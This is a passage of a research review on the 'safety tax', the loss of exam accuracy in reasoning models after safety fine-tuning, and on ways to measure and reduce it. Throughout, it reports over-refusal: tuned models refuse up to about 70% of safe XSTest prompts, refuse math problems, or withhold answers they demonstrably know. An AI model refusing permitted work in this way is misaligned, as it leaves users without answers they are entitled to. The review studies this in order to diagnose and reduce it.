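Training can also push models to say too much, which may hide the loss of an answer. Han (2026), in *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants*, described several versions of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. All were trained on the same tasks, but one version's training replies included extra context and help to avoid saying too little. Han then told the models to cover only what the user had asked. The version trained on fuller replies wrote 40 Chinese characters on average, compared with 22 for the baseline. A paired bootstrap, which redraws the 50 test questions many times and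 recomputes the gap each time, gave a 95% interval of 8 to 32 characters for the gap.

Han also gave the models the opening of a reply that already said enough. The baseline stopped there in 62 of 100 cases, while the version trained against short answers stopped in only 48. These were very short replies from a small model, so the effect may not be the same size in larger models. But the result shows why total length can mislead. If safety training shortens the reasoning while other training adds caveats and suggestions to the final reply, the total may hardly change even though the model no longer reaches an answer.

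Another option is to measure how similar the tuned model's replies are to the original's. Xie and colleagues did this for s1.1-7B on MATH500. They used two measures based on shared words and phrases, and two based on meaning. As they trained the model on more DirectRefusal examples, similarity fell and accuracy dropped from 56.6% to 16.4%.

Low similarity does not show what went wrong, because a refusal and a correct solution by another method both share few words with the original model's solution. Xie and colleagues attribute the low word overlap to the stock sentences that the tuned models repeat from their training data. Here, too, a tester can learn more from the distribution than from the average. If most replies closely resemble the original model's and the rest share almost nothing with them, the tuned model is probably refusing or skipping some questions. A moderate fall on every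 question would suggest a general change in how it writes. KL divergence by position can also show where in the reply the two models' predictions differ.

### Scores below guessing

Sometimes a published score is so low that it points to missing answers even without the replies. Let g be the score from blind guessing. If a model does at least as well as guessing whenever it answers, and a missing answer counts as wrong, then

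share answered ≤ score / g.

Xie and colleagues' MMLU-Pro results allow this test. They fine-tuned s1.1-7B on three safety datasets, including R1-ACT, whose reasoning traces follow fixed steps of understanding the request, assessing the harm and planning a reply. Their results also include Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ordinary chat model that s1.1-7B is based on.

| Model | GPQA | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
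|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.7% | 19.2% | 57.4% | – |
| s1.1-7B | 39.9% | 81.4% | 28.7% | 0% |
| s1.1-7B after DirectRefusal | 25.8% | 10.2% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| s1.1-7B after STAR-1 | 31.3% | 54.3% | 11.0% | 50.8% |
| s1.1-7B after R1-ACT | 24.7% | 20.0% | 4.3% | 18.8% |

Random guessing on MMLU-Pro scores about 11%. With 12,032 questions, chance would move that figure by only about 0.3 points, so the 4.3% scored by the model trained on R1-ACT is far too low to be bad luck. By the formula, the model gave a readable answer to at most 39% of the questions. The scorer must also have counted missing answers as wrong, because the original MMLU-Pro script picks a random option for them, which would have kept the score near 11%.

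The score before safety training is suspicious as well. Reasoning training more than quadrupled the chat model's MATH500 score, yet the resulting model, s1.1-7B, scored only half as much as the chat model on MMLU-Pro. If it was as accurate as the chat model when it answered, it answered half of the questions.

Xie and colleagues do not report how many replies lacked an answer, so the claim that many did is an inference. Their 5,000-token limit is a plausible cause, because some of the target model's replies reached the limit without ending even when it was only asked to rephrase safety examples. But s1.1-7B scored 81.4% on MATH500 under the same limit, and those problems also need long solutions, so the scorer may have failed to extract some of its MMLU-Pro answers. The chat model's score of 19.2% on MATH500, compared with 60.4% on the school arithmetic of GSM8K, also looks low enough to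 suggest a problem with extracting answers.

Refusals are a less likely explanation for the MMLU-Pro score of 4.3%. The model trained on R1-ACT had the lowest score, yet it refused far fewer safe XSTest prompts than the other two tuned models. Whatever the cause, the fall from 28.7% to 4.3% does not measure lost knowledge.

### Scores from option probabilities

Testers can avoid non-answers by scoring the model's most probable answer letter instead of a written reply, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for MMLU. Suppose a tuned model gives a probability of 96% to "I", the start of "I cannot help with that", 2% to B, and less to each of the other answer letters. The scorer compares only the answer letters, so it records B. If B is correct, the model earns the mark, although a user would almost always have received a refusal.

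Scoring a model by the probabilities it gives to the answer options cannot detect a refusal, a cut-off or a partial answer, so a stable score does not show that users still get answers. The method becomes useful when the tester also scores written replies. If only the written score falls, missing answers are a likely cause. If both scores fall, refusals cannot be the whole explanation.

The comparison works best for questions that a model can answer immediately. A reasoning model may need thousands of tokens to solve a problem, and its first-token probabilities don't reflect that work. Training could cut its reasoning short and lower its written score without affecting the score based on first-token probabilities.

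Zahraei and colleagues used option probabilities to study refusals. When a model answered, its most probable option matched its written answer 92.5% of the time. Results for single questions changed when they reversed or relabeled the options, so they relied only on averages over many questions.

### Repeated runs and chance

A model can answer a question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next without any training in between, so a tester needs to know how often this happens. Cao and colleagues had each model answer every question five times, with slightly more random sampling than usual. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 63.6% of the time on average, but it answered 85.0% of the questions correctly at least once. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 80.9% and 81.7%. A single run of the Llama model is a poor guide to which questions it can answer, although the 85.0% includes any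 lucky guesses.

Always choosing the most probable token doesn't remove all the variation, because small differences in how a graphics processor groups its calculations can change a reply. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) measured this by rerunning unmodified models four times on the same 472 harmful requests in a different order. Across 84 comparisons, the share of harmful replies changed by up to 2.75 percentage points. A change of that size after training could therefore have come from the hardware.

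The exact McNemar test can compare a model's exam answers before and after training. It counts the questions that changed from right to wrong and those that changed from wrong to right, and ignores questions whose result stayed the same. If training made no difference, the two kinds of change would be equally likely. The test gives the probability that chance alone would then produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

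In the invented example, 110 questions went from right to wrong or unanswered and 22 became right, a split that chance would almost never produce. Among the 900 questions the tuned model answered, 30 went from right to wrong and 22 became right. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The tester could conclude that missing answers lowered the score, but not that the remaining answers had become worse.

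Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points for the loss of 8.8 points. Comparing the results question by question reduces it to 1.1 points, because differences in difficulty between questions no longer add noise.

These calculations account for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. Xie and colleagues appear to report MATH500 scores of 16.4% and 29.0% in two experiments that both trained s1.1-7B on 600 unaltered DirectRefusal examples. If the conditions were the same, that gap is larger than many of the differences between safety datasets, and only repeated training runs would show how much of a loss comes from the data.

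## Whether the correct answer is still there when a model withholds it

Suppose a model scores 20 points lower on an exam after safety fine-tuning. If the training has suppressed correct answers, the model will lose most of those points by failing to give an answer. Measurements of its internal activity should still reveal the correct answer, and a little further training, even on unrelated material, should restore the score. If the training has damaged the model's ability to work out answers, it will write complete but wrong solutions. Measurements of its internal activity will also point to the wrong answers, and its score will recover slowly with further training.

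Researchers have tested parts of this, but mostly on models with no measured safety tax, so the evidence has to be pieced together.

### Refused questions that a model can answer

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) checked whether chat models have the knowledge they decline to give. They put all 3,668 four-option questions from WMDP, a benchmark on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in two forms. In the multiple-choice form, they took the model's most probable next token as its reply. In the open form, they removed the options, sampled ten replies from Llama and eight from Qwen, and searched them for refusal phrases.

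Llama refused in about 10% of its open-ended replies and Qwen in about 1%. In multiple choice, both models nearly always chose an answer. Llama's multiple-choice answers were right about as often on the questions it mostly refused in open-ended form as on those it never refused. Qwen chose the right answer for 40 of its 67 refused questions (60%), compared with 25% for blind guessing, though the sample is small.

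The refusals therefore did not mean that the models lacked the knowledge to answer. But the models may have withheld fewer correct answers than the multiple-choice scores imply, because picking the right option out of four is easier than writing the answer unaided.

To see where answers and refusals form, the researchers used a tuned lens. Normally only a model's last layer produces token probabilities. A tuned lens adds a small translator to each earlier layer and trains it to predict what the final probabilities will be. For the representation h at layer ℓ, it gives

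p_ℓ = softmax(W · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)),

where A_ℓ and b_ℓ are the translator, norm and W are the model's own last steps, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

For open questions, Epifantsev and colleagues tracked the token that usually starts a refusal. In Llama this is "I", which began 99.5% of the refusals and 1.7% of the other replies. Its probability rose gradually from about layer 11 to layer 25, and rose more on questions that Llama mostly refused. When the questions were multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of "I" stayed near zero. The jump looked the same whether or not Llama refused the question in open form. Qwen showed the same pattern, with the jump between layers 22 and 25.

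They also computed a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's representations of requests it refuses and requests it answers. Removing this direction from Llama's representations made the model less likely to refuse the open questions but barely changed the probability it assigned to the correct letter. This is more direct evidence that knowledge and refusal are separate.

A further experiment tested whether choosing a letter actively blocks refusal. The researchers disabled the ten attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another, that contributed most to the answer letters. They used questions that Llama mostly refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple choice. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and that of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers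 had neither effect. Choosing a letter therefore seems to block refusal to some extent, but 0.05 is still small compared with the probability of about 0.5 for "I" on similar questions when the options were present but nothing told the model to reply with only a letter.

In Qwen, removing ten heads disrupted the choice of the correct letter much less than in Llama, and refusal did not return. Qwen may spread that choice over more heads. It also refused so few open questions that there was little refusal to restore. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so the causal claim holds only for Llama.

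In the study, the instruction to reply with only a letter did more to prevent refusals than the presence of answer options. When exams such as GPQA and MMLU include this instruction, they may miss over-refusal that users would encounter when asking the same questions in their own words.

Many of the refusals in this study may be appropriate, given the subject of WMDP. The results show that a model can refuse a question it has the knowledge to answer, but they do not show that safety training suppresses answers to harmless questions.

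### Scores that come back

Research on forgetting provides evidence about harmless questions. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) use "spurious forgetting" to mean a drop in performance that leaves the underlying knowledge intact. They trained a new model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birthday and an employer, and then taught it to answer questions about them with close to 100% accuracy. They next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, and within 150 training steps its accuracy on the original people fell to about 10%.

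To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers took copies of the model from different points in its training on new people. They retrained each copy on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% even for the copy from the end of the training. The retraining contained none of the facts in the test, so the model must have kept them.

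The retraining was brief, with each question shown to the model once, but it used half of the old task's data and the same question format, so it was neither small nor unrelated to that task. Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on eight different tasks in sequence. Its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then rose again during training on a later one, which is closer to recovery through unrelated training. Refusal can return just as quickly, since ten examples restored it in a Llama 2 model that had lost it.

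*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, by Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), offers a mechanism. If all the new training examples push the model's representations in a common direction, the representations of old facts move that way too. Call the common shift s. Leaving aside a normalization step, the final layer W turns a shifted representation into the scores

W(h + s) = Wh + Ws.

The added term Ws favors the new answers by the same amount for every question, so they outrank the old ones. In a simplified model that Palit and colleagues built, the correct answer still ranked first among the old answers for most old facts, even when recall was at its lowest. Training also makes smaller changes that differ from fact to fact, and these do erase knowledge as they slowly accumulate.

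The researchers then tested OLMo 2 1B, a public language model, on facts it could already recall. They fine-tuned it on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages. Recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts did not recover. Palit and colleagues attribute this to the clues such products give about their manufacturers, which keep the common shift useful.

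They next subtracted the largest single component of the total change in each of the model's weight matrices. This restored most of the lost facts in both cases but also lowered recall of the new ones. Subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect. The model had therefore kept most of the facts it seemed to have lost.

Refusal training looks like an extreme case of this. Nearly all of its target replies begin with the same few words, so the updates should share a large component that favours that opening. If so, removing the largest component of each update should restore many harmless answers, and probably some harmful ones. However, Palit and colleagues did not test safety training, and the facts they studied can be recalled in a single step. A competition mathematics problem needs a long chain of steps, and small errors in several of them could add up to a wrong answer.

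### Answers that do not exist yet

Anyone who searches a model for a hidden answer assumes that the answer is there before the reasoning starts. This is often true of questions that only require recall. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on a corrected version of MMLU and on GPQA Diamond. They trained probes, small classifiers applied to a model's representations, to predict which option the model would finally choose. They also cut reasoning traces short and made the model pick a letter immediately. Finally, they used another model to check whether the unfinished trace had reached an answer.

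On MMLU, the probes and the forced letters were accurate from the start, well before the trace's text revealed an answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from the first step onward. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on, so most GPQA answers seem to form during the reasoning.

Smaller models take longer to reach an answer. In DeepSeek's models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the sizes used in most safety-tax experiments, probe accuracy on MMLU stayed flat for much of the reasoning trace and rose late. If safety training cuts such a model's reasoning short, the model may never reach even a fairly easy answer. The probes also predict the model's final choice, which may be wrong.

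GPQA answers usually appear before the end of the reasoning trace. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 80% confident, they saved half the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. This may be why Qwen3-8B's GPQA score didn't fall when STAR-1 training shortened its reasoning by more than half.

A model may also find the right answer and then abandon it. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) describe an AIME counting problem on which a DeepSeek model had the correct answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens it had second-guessed its count and changed the answer to 198. They read 80 cases in which a model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and in 54 the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer. No safety training was involved. A complete but wrong solution is weaker evidence of damage than it seems,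 because the trace may contain the right answer.

A model's internal activity also carries information about whether an answer is correct. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether the intermediate answers in a reasoning trace were correct. For one 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the probe was right 79% of the time at best, and already about 65% of the time a tenth of the way through the passage leading up to an answer.

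But predicting that a model will answer correctly doesn't show that it has already found the answer, just as a teacher can often tell which pupils will solve a problem before any of them has solved it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) supports this caution. It found that early in the reasoning, a model's representations add little to predictions across different questions once question difficulty is taken into account, though they could still help to separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

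A decision to refuse forms much earlier than a GPQA answer. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave four reasoning models harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. They trained a classifier to predict refusal from the representation of the first reasoning token. Given one request the model later refused and one it later answered, the classifier correctly identified which was refused 84% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the first fifth of a trace, different continuations of the same trace nearly always led to the same outcome.

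Ri and colleagues did not use exam questions. If their finding also holds for exams, then when a model refuses a GPQA question, the refusal is usually determined before the model has worked out an answer. A probe would then find no answer, even though the model could have produced one by continuing to reason. So on questions that need several steps, a probe's failure to find an answer does not prove that fine-tuning damaged the model's ability to answer.

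### A habit of brief reasoning

MATH500 and AIME problems contain few words that could trigger a refusal, yet scores on both fell after safety fine-tuning. This is evidence against the simplest version of the suppression hypothesis, in which risky words in a question cause the model to refuse. The model may have refused math problems anyway, as Llama 3 did after Xue and colleagues trained it on refusals and Alpaca. It may also have lost mathematical ability.

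A third possibility is that the model has learned to reason briefly or not at all, so its skills are intact but it stops before using them fully. It would give complete but wrong answers, as a damaged model would, but its score could recover quickly, as it would after suppression. The two predictions that seemed to distinguish damage from suppression could therefore conflict.

Training without safety data can also create such a habit. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that ordinary instruction training can quickly make small reasoning models stop producing complete, non-empty traces. Many instruction datasets have no reasoning in their replies. Accuracy sometimes held up even as the traces disappeared, so a tester looking only at scores would have missed the change. Masking, which excludes chosen parts of the training text from the objective, reduced the collapse.

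*The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) made models skip their reasoning traces without changing any parameters, which gives an idea of how much skipping reasoning can hurt performance. The table shows the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with average token counts in parentheses.

| Test | With reasoning | Reasoning skipped |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.3% (1,687) | 87.6% (268) |
| MATH500 | 93.0% (4,100) | 78.0% (781) |
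| AIME 2025 | 40.0% (15,024) | 26.7% (1,352) |
| GPQA Diamond | 47.5% (8,447) | 19.2% (688) |

These losses are as large as many of the reported safety taxes, although the model's ability could not have changed. The GPQA score is below what guessing would give, so it probably includes some non-answers. A stronger DeepSeek model in the same study lost almost nothing on GPQA or MATH500. It wrote about as many tokens as before even though its reasoning trace was empty, which suggests that it reasoned in the reply instead.

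Zhou and colleagues limited the length of the reasoning instead of removing it. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model scored 41.4% on GPQA Diamond with 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 55.6% with 10,000. That 14-point gap is close to the 15 points that a DeepSeek model of the same size lost after DirectRefusal training in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, so shorter reasoning alone could explain most of that loss. Without reasoning lengths from that experiment, the match is only suggestive. Some of Zhou and colleagues' scores may be averages or smoothed values, because they don't correspond to a whole number of questions. For example, their score of 48.2% at 4,000 tokens would be 95.4 of 198 questions.

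Training on short reasoning does not necessarily lower scores. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained a model on 1,000 reasoning traces that were chosen for being short but still contained real solutions. Across several mathematics tests, it scored 2.8% higher in relative terms than a model trained on randomly chosen traces, and it used fewer tokens.

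Safety examples with formulaic reasoning also did little harm. In one version of their safety data, Zhang, Loye and colleagues replaced free reasoning with a fixed checklist of eight kinds of harm. Average scores on mathematics and programming changed by less than two points in all four models they trained, whereas examples with empty reasoning traces had caused large losses in two of the same models. The losses may depend on whether the training replies contain any reasoning at all, which makes it more likely that the affected models learned to skip reasoning than that they learned to keep it short.

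Neither habit easily explains one result with SafeChain, whose traces are long. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), researchers trained four reasoning models on SafeChain mixed with mathematics examples that included full reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 still fell by about 20%. The researchers suggest that complex safety data may interfere with or suppress a model's reasoning, but a lower score alone can't show whether the reasoning survived. They used SafeChain as a baseline for their own method. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found almost no loss when they trained a DeepSeek model on SafeChain in a similar way.

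### An experiment to separate the three

Testing the three explanations requires a model that has clearly lost accuracy, such as s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal, and the original model. The tester would first read the replies, then try several ways to recover the lost answers. Each explanation predicts a different set of results.

| What the tester does | If answers are suppressed | If ability is damaged | If the model has a habit of brief reasoning |
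|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the lost answers | mostly refusals and other non-answers | full-length solutions with mistakes | short or empty reasoning, often followed by a wrong answer |
| Starts each reply with the original model's first few lines | most answers return | mistakes continue | some answers return, if the model keeps reasoning |
| Blocks the marker that ends the reasoning | refusals mostly continue | mistakes continue | most answers return |
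| Limits the original model to the tuned model's reasoning length, on questions both answer | there was little gap to begin with | the original stays ahead | the gap closes |
| Retrains briefly on long reasoning about another subject | quick recovery | slow recovery | quick recovery |

Blocking the end marker should distinguish a habit from suppression, since Ri and colleagues found that forcing models to reason for longer did not change how settled their refusals were. However, blocking the marker can push a model into unfamiliar text and cause new mistakes. Limiting the original model's length avoids this problem and should distinguish a habit from damage.

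Every step needs a control, because it may raise scores for reasons unrelated to safety training. When Muennighoff and colleagues made s1-32B reason for longer, its GPQA score rose from 56.6% to 59.6%, with no safety training to undo. A gain in the safety-tuned model would count as recovery only if it were larger than the control's gain.

Retraining needs a stricter control because s1-32B learned its long reasoning from only 1,000 examples. If a few hundred examples restored a safety-tuned model's score, they might have taught it to reason again from scratch. The tester should also train the ordinary chat model underlying the reasoning model on the same examples. If the chat model improves just as quickly, the safety-tuned model's fast recovery is not evidence that its reasoning survived safety training.

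The model could also refuse some questions, skip its reasoning on others and make real mistakes on the rest. The tester should therefore apply each step to the same questions and record which ones the model then answers correctly.

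## Training methods that limit the loss

Most attempts to reduce the safety tax start from the hypothesis that the loss comes from training a model on text unlike its own. Refusals written by people or another model contain wording that the target model would rarely choose. Training on them changes how probable the model finds different texts (a distribution shift), and this change may affect its answers to science and mathematics questions that were not in the training data.

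This is plausible because imitation training pushes the model harder on unfamiliar text. The push for each token is proportional to one minus the token's current probability. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how unfamiliar different safety examples were to Qwen3-1.7B. The typical token probability was about 0.14 in examples from STAR-1, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote, and about 0.65 in examples Qwen3-1.7B wrote itself. The typical push was therefore less than half as strong for the model's own examples.

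Research on other kinds of training supports this idea. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used imitation and reinforcement learning to train a Qwen chat model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, then tested it on unrelated exams such as MMLU. When the two methods reached the same skill on the new task, imitation lowered the other scores much more. The KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in how much the other scores fell.

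They also controlled the shift in an experiment. A small image network that could already recognize clothing learned to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many sets of labels were equally right. When the researchers picked the set closest to the network's existing predictions, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the shift matters, though the network had only three layers and the task had nothing to do with safety. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) adds a qualification from a simplified mathematical model, in which reinforcement learning forgot less than imitation only when the original distribution had several peaks. When it had one, imitation could do better.

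### Rewriting refusals in the model's own words

In February 2026, Xie and colleagues applied the hypothesis to safety data. They asked the target model to rewrite each example's reasoning trace in its own words, and then to do the same with the reply. They rejected any rewrite that had not ended after 5,000 tokens or that contained phrases such as "rephrase", a sign that the model was commenting on its instructions. If a rewritten trace or reply was rejected, they used the original text instead. They then trained the model with the same settings as for the unaltered examples.

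In one example, a user asked how to sell cannabis online. DirectRefusal's stock trace, "I should not answer this question!", became "For safety, I must not answer this question." The new reply still refused but also suggested selling e-books or courses.

The table gives results for s1.1-7B. "Safe replies" is the average over three sets of harmful prompts, some of them jailbreaks.

| Safety training | GPQA | MATH500 | GSM8K | Average of four exams | Safe replies |
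|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| DirectRefusal | 25.8% | 10.2% | 26.6% | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 37.9% | 65.6% | 71.1% | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 31.3% | 54.3% | 66.3% | 40.7% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 34.8% | 64.4% | 69.7% | 44.1% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 24.7% | 20.0% | 35.2% | 21.1% | 98.4% |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 31.3% | 59.0% | 60.0% | 42.3% | 98.4% |

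The scores here on the fourth exam, MMLU-Pro, probably reflect many missing answers. Rewriting DirectRefusal recovers about four-fifths of the loss with or without that exam. The model trained on rewritten refusals got only four fewer GPQA questions right than the original, which could be chance, but it solved 79 fewer MATH500 problems, too large a drop to be chance.

Rewriting the examples recovered less of the loss in the larger s1.1-32B. Its GPQA accuracy fell from 60.1% to 35.4% with the original examples and to 47.0% with the rewritten ones, so about half the loss remained. The rewritten examples also made the model less resistant to jailbreaks than the originals did, with safe replies on WildJailbreak at 82.0% rather than 91.6%.

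The results also depend on small details. When Xie and colleagues changed "This is" to "Below is" in the prompt for rewriting replies, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 31.8% on GPQA instead of 37.9%.

### Similarity and cause

Xie and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether a larger shift goes with a larger loss. In the first, already described, similarity and MATH500 accuracy fell together as the number of unaltered DirectRefusal examples rose from 100 to 600. In the second, they used 600 examples throughout and raised the share that was rewritten from 0% to 100%. Similarity increased, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

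The correlation between similarity and accuracy does not show that the shift caused the loss, because both are measured on the same replies. A refusal or a skipped solution lowers both, whatever caused it. A better test would measure before training how unfamiliar the safety examples are to the model, then check whether that predicts the loss. In the first experiment, a larger dataset also meant more training steps and more practice at refusing.

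The experiment with the rewritten share is stronger, because the researchers changed the data while holding its size constant. It shows that rewriting helps, but rewriting changes several things at once. DirectRefusal repeats one trace a thousand times, and rewriting replaces it with varied wording. Kim and Kim found that varied refusal statements alone reduced over-refusal in some chat models, so variety might also protect exam scores. The rewritten replies may also offer more help, as the one about cannabis does. Having a different model rewrite the examples would separate these effects, because it would add variety without making the text more familiar to the model being trained.

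### Ten examples are enough to teach refusal

Training a model to refuse takes very little data. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on just ten examples from each dataset, and the share of safe replies rose from 38% to about 90% with DirectRefusal, 98% with STAR-1 and 88% with R1-ACT. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge it needed to refuse and that training mainly activated it.

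Ten examples did not teach the model when to refuse. Before safety training, it refused none of the safe XSTest prompts.

| Dataset | Safe XSTest prompts refused after ten examples | After the full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 48.2% | 50.2% |
| STAR-1 | 69.8% | 50.8% |
| R1-ACT | 56.2% | 18.8% |

The full R1-ACT dataset of 959 examples includes 100 harmless requests with helpful answers, whereas the ten sampled requests were all harmful. This difference probably explains much of the full dataset's improvement. Xie and colleagues give no exam scores for the ten-example models, so it is unclear whether a tiny dataset avoids the safety tax. Training on just 100 DirectRefusal examples lowered the MATH500 score from 81.4% to 56.6%. Xie and colleagues also give no XSTest results for models trained on rewritten examples, so the effect of rewriting on over-refusal is unknown.

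### Changing fewer parameters

A rival explanation puts the damage down to how training changes the model's parameters. Full fine-tuning can alter every number in a weight matrix W independently. LoRA keeps W fixed and learns a restricted change,

W′ = W + (α/r) BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the scale. With r = 1, the change to even a huge matrix runs in a single direction.

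Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three DeepSeek models on the unmodified DirectRefusal dataset. Rank-1 LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, but their scores on AIME, GPQA and programming tests stayed close to those of the original models. The largest drops were slight, such as the 8-billion-parameter model's on AIME.

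They also estimated how many directions full fine-tuning uses by computing the stable rank of the weight change ΔW, which is the sum of ΔW's squared entries divided by the square of its largest stretching factor. In most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, the stable rank was between 40 and 100. If refusal needs only one direction, the others may disturb reasoning without making the model safer.

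In a simplified linear model, they proved that LoRA's damage to an old skill is at most roughly

C · (r − r₀)/d,

where r₀ is the number of directions the new skill needs, d is the stable rank of the old skill, and C is a constant. The limit is low when the old skill is spread over many directions, as they suppose complex reasoning to be. The theory predicts that LoRA should protect simpler skills less well, and it did fail to give a good tradeoff in an ordinary chat model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. But that model was also much smaller than the others, which might be the real reason.

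These results show that unfamiliar text does not always cause a large loss, since LoRA and full fine-tuning used the same text. Both explanations could still be right, because a change in one direction may also barely change the model's predictions on ordinary questions.

Xie and colleagues' own low-rank comparison does not help decide between them. They used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the original parameters at lower precision. After training on unaltered DirectRefusal examples, the model kept an average exam score of 58.0%, but its share of safe replies stayed at 38.3%. Its scores on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and all three safety tests matched the untrained model's to the decimal. Either the training had almost no effect or some of the original model's figures were put in the wrong row, so the preserved accuracy does not show that QLoRA protects reasoning.

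The rewritten examples did work with QLoRA. They raised safe replies to 98.7%, and the exam average was 59.2%, slightly above the original 57.8%.

### Examples that the model writes itself

In ThinkSafe, published in January 2026, Lee and colleagues have the model write its own safety examples from scratch instead of rewriting refusals from another source. They take harmful and harmless prompts from SafeChain and insert an instruction before each harmful one, such as "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The model then reasons and replies. It answers the harmless prompts without the instruction. A safety classifier removes unsafe replies, and the model trains on the rest with the instruction deleted.

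Lee and colleagues justify this with a short piece of mathematics. Let p be the original model's distribution over replies to a prompt, α the probability that one of those replies passes the classifier, and p⁺ the distribution of the replies that pass. For any source q whose replies all pass,

KL(q ‖ p) = −log α + KL(q ‖ p⁺).

The formula holds because p equals α times p⁺ on every passing reply. Training only on safe replies makes the divergence at least −log α, which is about 3.0 if one reply in twenty passes. The other term is zero only when q equals p⁺, the model's own distribution over safe replies, so replies from another source can't lower the divergence further. ThinkSafe reaches this minimum on harmless prompts, but on harmful prompts its added instruction shifts the wording somewhat. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a small divergence doesn't guarantee good exam scores.

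Self-written data does little to improve safety if the model writes it without the instruction. In a comparison run, the researchers sampled five replies to each prompt without the instruction and kept the prompt only if all five passed. A harmful prompt that the model refuses half the time would be kept about once in 32 tries, so most of the prompts kept were ones the model already handled safely. After training on this data, Qwen3-8B was no safer than before.

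ThinkSafe improved safety in all seven models that Lee and colleagues tested, with little loss in exam scores. In Qwen3-4B, the share of harmful replies on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 38.2% to 9.6%. Its GPQA score rose from 52.3% to 53.8%, and its refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 0.8% to 2.8%. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B remained much less safe, with harmful replies to 40.2% of HarmBench prompts, down from 57.0%. Its GPQA score fell from 46.7% to 45.2%.

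Qwen3-8B appears to gain nine points on GPQA after safety training, from 50.7% to 59.7%, but the starting score is doubtful. Other researchers have measured the model at 57% to 59% before safety training. All six safety-trained versions in the study scored between 57% and 62%, including one trained on DirectRefusal, even though safety data does not teach physics. Truncated or unreadable answers may have lowered the starting score in this study.

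An experiment with swapped data supports the distribution hypothesis more directly. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B each write a set of safety data, then trained each model on the other's. Qwen3's average exam score fell by 22.6 points, from about 65% to about 42%. R1-Distill is the weaker reasoner, but its own average was 54%, so its weaker reasoning does not fully explain Qwen3's drop. Both datasets came from the same prompts and instruction, so the main difference between them was which model wrote the text.

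Lee and colleagues also deleted the reasoning traces from the self-written refusals but kept them in the harmless examples. The average exam score of R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 67.6% to 64.1%. Familiar wording therefore did not fully protect this model, and some of the loss may come from teaching it to skip its reasoning.

### Learning from the model's own replies

Examples that a model writes for its own training stay fixed while the model changes, so by the end of training they no longer match what it would write. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that avoids this. The model learns from replies it has just written (on-policy training) and from a copy of itself (self-distillation).

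The model in training, called the student, first replies to a plain prompt. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, then reads the same prompt with a safety instruction added. At every position in the student's reply y, the teacher predicts the next token, and training reduces

Σ_t KL( p_teacher(· | c, x, y_<t) ‖ p_student(· | x, y_<t) ),

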